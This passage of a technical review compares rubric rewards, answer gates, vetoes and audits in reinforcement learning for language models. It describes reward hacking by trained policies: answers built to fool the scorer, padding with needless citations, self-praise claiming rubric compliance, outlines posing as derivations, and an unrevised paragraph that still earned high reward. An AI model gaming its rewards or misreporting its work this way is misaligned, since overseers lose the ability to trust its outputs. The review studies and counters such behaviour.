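Training raises p but can also raise q, which went from 56% to 98% here. Moya and colleagues give two reasons. First, if the check accepts an error that the policy already makes often, training reinforces that error often. Second, an update that favors right answers over rejected ones can favor accepted errors even more if those errors share features with the right answers. In a simpler simulation, correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

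They also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training record alone, because the prompts, answers and check results would look the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. Detecting the errors requires outside information, such as an audit of some accepted answers. Moya and colleagues used audits to steer each update away from accepted errors without changing the overall acceptance rate, to a first approximation. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Their audits were always right, which can't be guaranteed when people or stronger models do the auditing.

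### How often do judges accept bad responses?

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, measured false acceptances. They gave a scoring model 1,000 deliberately flawed responses to questions about images, 250 of each of four kinds. In one setup, a program compared values extracted from the response with the reference wherever possible, while in the other, the model judged everything. The table gives the percentage of undeserved credit in each case.

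| Flawed response | With program | Without program |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5 | 15.1 |
| Irrelevant | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| Written to fool the scorer | 18.0 | 21.2 |

Accuracy on ordinary responses was 95.0% with the program and 95.3% without it, so a test on ordinary responses would not have shown the difference. The responses without a final answer matter most for a gate. Their reasoning may mention the right answer several times, but they never give it as the final answer. When the extracting model was also given the reference values, the error rate on these responses rose from 11.5% to 15.7%. Chen and colleagues' judge seems to have made the same kind of mistake when it supplied the missing answer from the reference.

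These rates come from a fixed set of responses, but a policy in training can keep finding new ones that work. Gupta and Joshi therefore warn that such audits may understate the risk.

A lenient check can also bring back padding. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained policies with deliberately weakened checks. One check tested whether an answer's citations were sufficient, and the policy trained with it learned to add unnecessary citations. In every replication run, this policy scored lower on the exact reward than one trained on that reward. A gate that accepts any answer mentioning the right result has the same weakness. For example, a policy could pass the bicarbonate question by listing 15, 150 and 780 mEq.

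### Answers that claim to be correct

Some policies learn to earn credit by praising their own answers. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on science questions with a rubric reward and no answer gate, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. They compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning. In the baseline, the model learned from complete answers written by a stronger model that could see the rubric. In the alternative, on-policy distillation (OPD), the model wrote its own answers and learned from the stronger model's next-word predictions.

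After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the baseline model's responses for claims about their own correctness or compliance with the rubric, compared with 1.7% of the other model's. For a prompt requesting a derivation in statistical physics, the baseline's response included statements that it contained the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. It got full marks, while the other model's response, which had actual formulas, got 0.648.

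Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, telling it to ignore such claims and quote evidence for each content criterion. The baseline's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the alternative's barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. They suspect that the baseline learned to make such claims from the stronger model, which they had told to maximize the rubric score. Removing that instruction didn't solve the problem, because a new baseline learned to write outlines, with lines such as "Provide a quantitative example". Regrading cut its score from 0.677 to 0.362.

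Comparing a short final answer with a reference would stop a response that only praises itself, but not one that gives the right answer and then claims to have derived it. That second response passes the gate, and the judge may still give it rubric points for the missing derivation.

### Rejecting right answers

The judge in Dr. SCI also rejected good answers. One question asked for the medical definition of a leiomyoma, and the policy boxed "a benign neoplasm composed of smooth muscle cells". The judge found this factually correct but rejected it because the reference also mentioned common locations, slow growth and possible symptoms. It also faulted the answer for not calling the tumor non-cancerous, which is what "benign" means. The judge is instructed to answer "No" when in doubt, which encourages this strictness.

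Under a hard gate, one such mistake removes all of a response's credit. In the version of the bicarbonate example where D also reaches 150 mEq and meets every rubric item, the check might wrongly reject D's answer. If it did, D would still keep its 5.3 rubric points under the additive reward with an answer weight of 4, and its advantage would be +0.62. Under the hard gate, D would earn 0 and have the same advantage as the wrong answers, −0.58, so training would discourage the best answer in the group.

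If A is the only right answer and the check rejects it, the hard gate does less harm than the additive reward. Under the gate, every answer earns 0 and the policy learns nothing, while the additive reward reinforces B, the thorough wrong answer.

False rejections also make groups in which no answer earns a reward more common. If the policy solves a question 10% of the time and the check rejects half of its right answers, only 5% of its answers earn a reward. With eight answers per group, the share of groups with no reward rises from 43% to 66%.

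A rejection rate that high is realistic for science questions. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checks recognize, on average, 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct and had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't necessarily help. On one mathematics test in the review, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J was about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the model.

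Some evidence suggests that false acceptances harm training more than false rejections. Rad and colleagues, also in the review, trained programming models with random errors in the check and a J of 0.3. The score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. The 1.4-point difference is small, but it favors a strict check over a lenient one with the same J.

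Strict completeness checks also have a drawback, because they reward longer final answers. The judge listed six key points for the leiomyoma question. If a policy includes each one independently 80% of the time, it passes 0.8⁶ = 26% of the time. If it raises that to 95% per point, it passes 74% of the time. Under a hard gate, the whole reward depends on passing, so the policy has an incentive to add details to the box even when the question asks only for a definition. The instruction to reject factual errors limits this, but the check doesn't penalize details that are true but unnecessary.

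### Right answers from bad reasoning

An answer check can work perfectly and still reward a solution with faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues (ACL 2026) studied such solutions by training a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, only on whether its final answers to mathematics problems were right. Four annotators then examined its correct answers on four benchmarks and sorted the faulty reasoning into six types.

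| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Uses an invalid method that happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests three cases and declares a rule for all | 21 |
| Miracle step | Jumps from confused work to the right result | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case needed | 18 |
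| Irrelevant error | Gets −5 instead of 5, then takes the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these faults are more serious than others. Forgetting to rule out x = 0 leaves a gap in an otherwise sound solution, while a miracle step means the written reasoning didn't produce the answer.

Mang and colleagues suspect that miracle steps often come from memory. They asked the model for a final answer with no reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely candidates. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other faults. This is consistent with the model recalling answers from its original training data, but doesn't prove that it did.

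### A reward for the whole solution

Mang and colleagues' remedy was a rubric reward model. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem, with criteria that any valid method could satisfy, such as stated conditions, complete arguments and explicit links between steps. Gemini also scored sample solutions, and the researchers trained a 4B model to predict those scores. The trained model detected faulty reasoning better than a general process reward model, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.69 compared with 0.38.

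Mang and colleagues then repeated the original training with this score in place of the answer check. With 1,024 attempts per AIME problem, the rubric-trained model found right answers to about 84% of problems, compared with 58% for the answer-trained model. The rate of soundly reasoned solutions rose more, from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer, more detailed solutions.

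Gemini shaped the training reward and also judged which solutions were sound in the test, so both could share its biases. This is less worrying because Mang and colleagues found that its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators (an F1 score of 0.90) and didn't favor the rubric-trained model.

Their defense of the longer solutions is weaker. They rule out padding because longer solutions were less likely to be sound (a correlation of −0.24). But padding would appear as a correlation between length and rubric reward, which they don't report. The correlation they do report may also arise because harder problems produce longer and less sound solutions.

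### Can rubric credit inside the gate fix this?

Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check rather than using it to gate a rubric, so their results support scoring the reasoning but don't test a gate. The argument for combining an answer check with a rubric is that the check keeps well-written wrong solutions from being rewarded, and the rubric separates right answers reached by sound reasoning from lucky ones. *AutoRubric* (2026) reports that combining the two kinds of reward made models' reasoning about images more faithful. It builds its rubrics from steps that successful attempts have in common, so a shortcut shared by those attempts could end up in the rubric.

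Under GRPO, the effect depends on the other answers in the group. Suppose two of eight answers are right, one reached through sound reasoning with a rubric score of 0.9 and the other reached by luck with a score of 0.3. The table shows their advantages.

| Reward | Sound answer | Lucky answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check alone | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Product | +2.50 | +0.50 |
| Base of 0.6 plus bonus | +2.03 | +1.38 |

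The product gives the sound answer a clearly higher reward, but training still reinforces the lucky one because it scores higher than the six wrong answers. The base reward that protects brief right answers also protects lucky ones.

If the lucky answer is the only one that passes, its advantage is +2.65 under all three rewards, because standardization cancels the rubric score. This is most likely on hard questions, where a policy that can't derive the answer may still produce it from memorization or by chance. A second gate could prevent this by giving no reward to a right answer whose reasoning scores too low. It would also reject more good answers, including brief ones like A, and leave more groups with no reward.

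Even then, the result would depend on how well the rubric judge recognizes bad reasoning. In Mang and colleagues' test, 17.6% of the right answers that got a perfect ten from their reward model rested on faulty reasoning.

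## Can a gate work when there is no single right answer?

Open-ended tasks such as medical advice and reports often have no short final answer for a gate to check, so researchers have tied the reward to other conditions: essential criteria, minimum standards for a whole group, bans on known exploits, valid output files, and prerequisites between criteria. Most of these conditions don't test whether an individual answer is right. In two studies, a requirement worked better as a gate than as extra points in the reward, but in a third, strict gates did worse than a plain sum.

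A parent who writes "My baby has a fever" could get many good replies, and no reference reply would match them all. But a reply that dismisses a newborn's fever is plainly wrong and dangerous, however much useful advice it includes. A gate for such questions needs a condition that every acceptable answer meets and that bad answers often fail.

### Essential criteria

The most direct substitute for an answer check is a short list of criteria that an answer can't do without. Yu and colleagues, who measured false acceptances on flawed answers to image questions, also trained a policy this way. Their rubrics divide criteria into Essential and Additional. A program or a judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a failure, and a score from 0.5 up to but not including 1 counts as partly met. The reward is

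$$R = m\,f \sum_k w_k s_k, \qquad m = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if one or more Essential criteria fail} \\ 0 & \text{if two or more are only partly met} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here s_k is the score on criterion k and w_k is its weight. The factor f is 0 for an answer that repeats itself in a loop or mixes languages, and 1 otherwise.

This gate can be much stricter than an answer check. The Essential items on the bicarbonate rubric are the formula and the dose. B, C and D give the wrong dose, and A, the brief correct answer, leaves out the formula, so all four earn 0. A gate on the dose alone would have rewarded A.

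The problem grows with the number of Essential criteria. The archosaur question has four, all yes-or-no. A policy that meets each one 70% of the time, independently, passes the gate only 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% of the time. When a reference answer is available, Yu and colleagues have the model that writes the rubric confirm that the reference meets every Essential criterion. This catches wrong criteria, but not those that another good answer could reasonably leave out.

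Whether an answer passes the gate also depends on the other answers in its group, because Yu and colleagues rescale each criterion's scores within the group before applying the gate. Suppose the threshold for this rescaling is 0.5, and three transcriptions of a sign score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 for similarity to the true text. Rescaling changes these to 0, 0.4 and 1, so the middle answer now fails. If they had scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, rescaling would have raised the best score to 0.5, which counts as partly met and can pass. Yes-or-no checks keep their original scores.

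Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model that accepts images, on three collections of questions. They compared their method with training on the final answer alone by average score on 15 benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 73.5.

| Training questions | Answer only | Rubric with essential gate |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

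The gains are consistent but small, and scores on some individual benchmarks fell. With the OpenMMR questions, the score on the mathematics benchmark We-Math was 7.0 points higher than under answer-only training, but with the DeepVision questions, the score on DynaMath, another mathematics benchmark, was 3.6 points lower. Yu and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint by its average on these same benchmarks, which inflates the scores of both methods.

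The comparison doesn't isolate the gate, because Yu and colleagues never trained a policy with the same rubric and no gate. The rubric run also had additional criteria, rescaled scores and a specially trained scoring model, any of which could explain the improvement.

The questions also mostly have known answers, since all three collections were built for training with answer checks. In the data for the scoring model, a program could check 61% of the criteria, and 85% of the questions had at least one such criterion. So the essential gate in this study usually includes an answer check. The results are encouraging for questions with a known answer and some extra requirements, but they provide little evidence about open-ended advice.

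### Rejecting a whole group

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, worked with tasks that have a reference answer but no reliable way to match it. In one, the model revises a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. Another uses the medical questions of Gunjal and colleagues. The reward measures how likely the model finds the reference answer after each sampled piece of reasoning:

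$$r_i = \sum_j v_j\,\pi(y_j \mid q, c_i, y_{<j}), \qquad v_j = \frac{e^{\omega \sigma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega \sigma_k}}$$

Here q is the question, c_i is the reasoning in rollout i, y_j is token j of the reference answer, and π is the probability the model assigns to that token. The standard deviation σ_j measures how much this probability varies across the group, and ω controls how strongly the weights v_j favor tokens that vary. The full version also limits very high and very low probabilities. The weighting matters because the reasoning typically has a noticeable effect on the probability of only 2% to 3% of the tokens in a long reference answer.

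This reward does not depend on the answer the policy writes. In one run on paragraph revision, the policy learned to return the paragraph unrevised while still earning a high reward. Standardization makes this worse, because some answers in a group of 16 useless ones still score above the group's average.

Xu and colleagues therefore use a rubric to decide whether to learn from the group at all. The policy's starting model writes up to ten yes-or-no criteria for each question and later marks the answers against them. A group has to pass two tests:

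- At least one answer in the group must meet each criterion.
- The top quarter of answers by reward must each meet at least 60% of the criteria.

If a group fails either test, training skips it and repeats the question in a later pass. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini, used as an evaluator, rated the trained model's answer above the untrained model's.

| Training signal | Paragraph revision | Medical questions |
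|---|---|---|
| Rubric as reward | 55.9 | 53.4 |
| Reference-likelihood reward | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Both rewards, equally weighted | 54.6 | 52.1 |
| Reference-likelihood reward with gate | 61.6 | 56.1 |
| The same, with uninformative questions removed | 63.7 | 57.6 |

Adding the rubric to the reward made the results worse, while using it as a gate improved them. The policy trained on the summed reward also stopped revising paragraphs. Xu and colleagues compare the summed reward with the last row of the table, which combines the gate with a filter on the training questions. In that comparison, the gate leads by 9.1 points on revision and 5.5 on medicine. Without the filter, it leads by 7.0 and 4.0.

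Even the smaller lead may not come entirely from gating. Xu and colleagues say the two versions used identical rubric judgments, but their appendices show otherwise. GPT-4o graded each criterion from 0 to 2 for the reward, while the policy's starting model gave yes-or-no verdicts for the gate, on criteria it had written itself. They also tested the sum only with equal weights. The comparison favors gating, but it doesn't rule out that a better-designed sum could do as well.

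After training with the full method, answers to new medical questions met 77.6% of their criteria, up from 51.7%. The rubric contributed no points to the reward, so meeting more criteria didn't directly raise it. But Xu and colleagues don't report the same measurement for a policy trained without the gate, so some of the increase may come from the reference-likelihood reward.

A group test is also poor at detecting individual wrong answers. In the bicarbonate group, at least one answer meets each of the seven criteria, so the group passes the first test. Because there are four answers, the second test applies only to the one with the highest reward. If that is B, which meets six of the seven criteria (86%), the group passes despite B's misplaced decimal. If it is A, which meets only two (29%), training discards the group. The gate would protect against a policy that has stopped doing the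 task, but here it would favor the thorough wrong answer over the brief right one. Any preference for the correct dose would have to come from the reference-likelihood reward.

### Vetoes for known exploits

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, add a gate only after a policy has found a way around the rubric. At each training step, a judge compares the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with an answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the policy's answer seems to exploit a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a new one that forbids the trick. Breaking one of these new criteria sets the reward to zero:

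$$R_{\text{veto}} = s \prod_{k \in V} c_k$$

Here s is the share of all criteria met, V is the set of veto criteria, and c_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't.

In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script and the policy wrote Python code. The rubric had required only that the output be a script, so the judge added a veto criterion requiring a broadcast script and ruling out a programming one. If the rubric then had ten criteria and the code met the other nine, it would earn 0.9 under a plain average but 0 under the veto. Other vetoes covered repeated paragraphs, placeholders, and self-praise.

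If the judge finds no exploit, it looks for the most important difference in quality between the two answers and adds or sharpens an ordinary criterion. Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Arena-Hard compares a model's answers to difficult chat requests with a reference model's. InfoBench and FollowBench test how well a model follows instructions.

| Reward | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
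|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Exploit criteria averaged in | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Exploit criteria as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Vetoes, but no GPT-4.1 answer for comparison | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
| Full method | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5 |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the new criteria act as vetoes. Scores were higher with vetoes on all three benchmarks, by a modest 1.0 to 2.1 points, but Li and colleagues repeated training with different random seeds only for the full method. Most of the full method's lead on Arena-Hard comes from adding the ordinary criteria.

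In the fourth row, the judge didn't have the GPT-4.1 answer and found exploits less reliably. Two stronger models both agreed with only 65.3% of its decisions, compared with 95.2% when it had the answer. The policy trained on these vetoes did worse than the fixed-rubric policy on both instruction-following tests. A mistaken veto removes all of a good answer's reward, just as a false rejection does under an answer gate.

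Vetoes also act slowly. Each one applies to a single prompt, and only when that prompt comes up again, about 94 steps later. In a run of 300 steps, each prompt appears about three times. Meanwhile, the policy can use the same trick on other prompts until the judge detects it there too.

### Checking that the work exists

For agents that produce files, a program can check whether there is anything to mark. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, built a set of office and research tasks in which an agent reads files, runs code and delivers a result such as a spreadsheet. A model playing the user marks the work against a hidden rubric and gives a score u from 0 to 1. Before that, a check sets v to 1 if the required files exist in valid formats and to 0 otherwise. The reward is

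$$R = v\,u$$

Tan and colleagues include the check to prevent reward hacking, such as an agent earning points for a convincing description of a spreadsheet it never made. Because the check involves little interpretation, it should also reject good work less often than a judge's verdict would. But a workbook full of wrong figures can pass as easily as a correct one, so the rubric is the only way to distinguish them.

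### Credit that depends on other credit

A rubric can also contain many small gates. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for a criterion only to the extent that the answer also meets its prerequisite criteria. For example, an answer should get little credit for concluding that low potassium is an unlikely cause of a patient's symptoms if it never explains that the patient's potassium is normal. This dependence runs one way, whereas criteria in the grouped rubrics of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* support one another.

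Before training, a model maps these dependencies for each question. The judge then estimates the probability p_i that an answer meets criterion i, and the method lowers it if a prerequisite is doubtful:

$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} \bigl(\hat{q}_j + (1 - \hat{q}_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

Pa(i) is the set of prerequisites of criterion i, and λ is the share of credit that remains when a prerequisite fails. λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted values, divided by the total positive weight. Setting every λ to 1 gives the plain sum, and setting every λ to 0 with yes-or-no verdicts gives hard gates.

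The effect on wrong answers depends on which criteria are prerequisites for which. Suppose the bicarbonate rubric makes the formula a strong prerequisite for the dose, which is the natural order of the reasoning. A has the right dose without the formula, so its score falls from 0.36 to 0.21. B has the formula but the wrong dose, so it stays at 0.81 and its lead over A grows. If the dose is instead a strong prerequisite for everything else, B falls to 0.16 and A stays at 0.36. This works like a soft gate on the final answer, and GRPO likewise cancels its effect when every answer in the group has the wrong dose.

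Lv and colleagues trained three models on medical, writing and legal tasks, changing only how the reward combined the criteria. The table gives average rubric scores on held-out tasks.

| Model | Plain sum | Hard gates | Soft dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.1 | 66.7 | 75.8 |

Hard gates did worse than the plain sum with every model. The first two rows are averages of three runs that differed little, so the gap there is unlikely to be due to chance. This is the clearest evidence against hard gating on open-ended tasks, but it concerns a particular kind of gate. Each medical rubric has about 11 criteria and 11 dependencies, so a single answer faces many gates, all controlled by the verdicts of a small judge, Qwen3-8B. One wrong verdict can remove credit from several other criteria. A hard gate did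 best in the programming experiments of Fan and colleagues, which used a single gate controlled by test cases.

The hard gates may also have been unusually crude. When the judge rated an answer as meeting both a criterion and its prerequisite, the gates left only 19% of the credit on average. A gate should leave credit unchanged in such cases, and 70% of dependent criteria have just one prerequisite. Failures further up a chain of prerequisites could explain some of the loss, but Lv and colleagues don't say how much. They also tried making the soft dependencies much stricter, so that a failed strong prerequisite left less than 1% of the credit and a failed weak one left 13%. That version scored 68.0 with Qwen2.5-7B, 4 points above the hard gates. The harm may therefore come partly from turning the judge's probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts.

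All these scores measure how well answers satisfy a rubric, so they can't show whether the answers became more accurate or less padded. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred the soft version to the plain sum in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. But they judged how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric and weren't asked to do expert fact-checking.

### Which of these gates test correctness?

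An essential criterion tests correctness if it states a fact or decision that the answer must get right. Dependencies can also test correctness if such a criterion is the prerequisite for the others. Xu and colleagues' criteria can also contain facts from the reference answer, but the gate applies them to the group, so an individual wrong answer can still pass. A veto tests correctness only if the exploit that prompted it was a factual error, and the file check doesn't test correctness.

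| Gate | Bad answers it stops | Bad answers it can let through |
|---|---|---|
| Essential criteria | Those with a key fact wrong or missing | Padded answers, or errors outside the essential list |
| Group rejection | Groups that fail the basic task | A wrong answer in an otherwise good group |
| Exploit vetoes | Repeats of a known trick on the same prompt | New tricks and honest mistakes |
| Valid files | Missing or unreadable work | Readable files with wrong contents |
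| Prerequisites | Conclusions without their supporting steps | Wrong conclusions with good supporting steps |

For medical advice, the closest equivalent to an answer check would be one essential criterion on the main decision, such as whether the patient needs emergency care. Doctors could agree on that decision even if they would word the rest of the reply differently. None of these studies compared training with and without such a gate.
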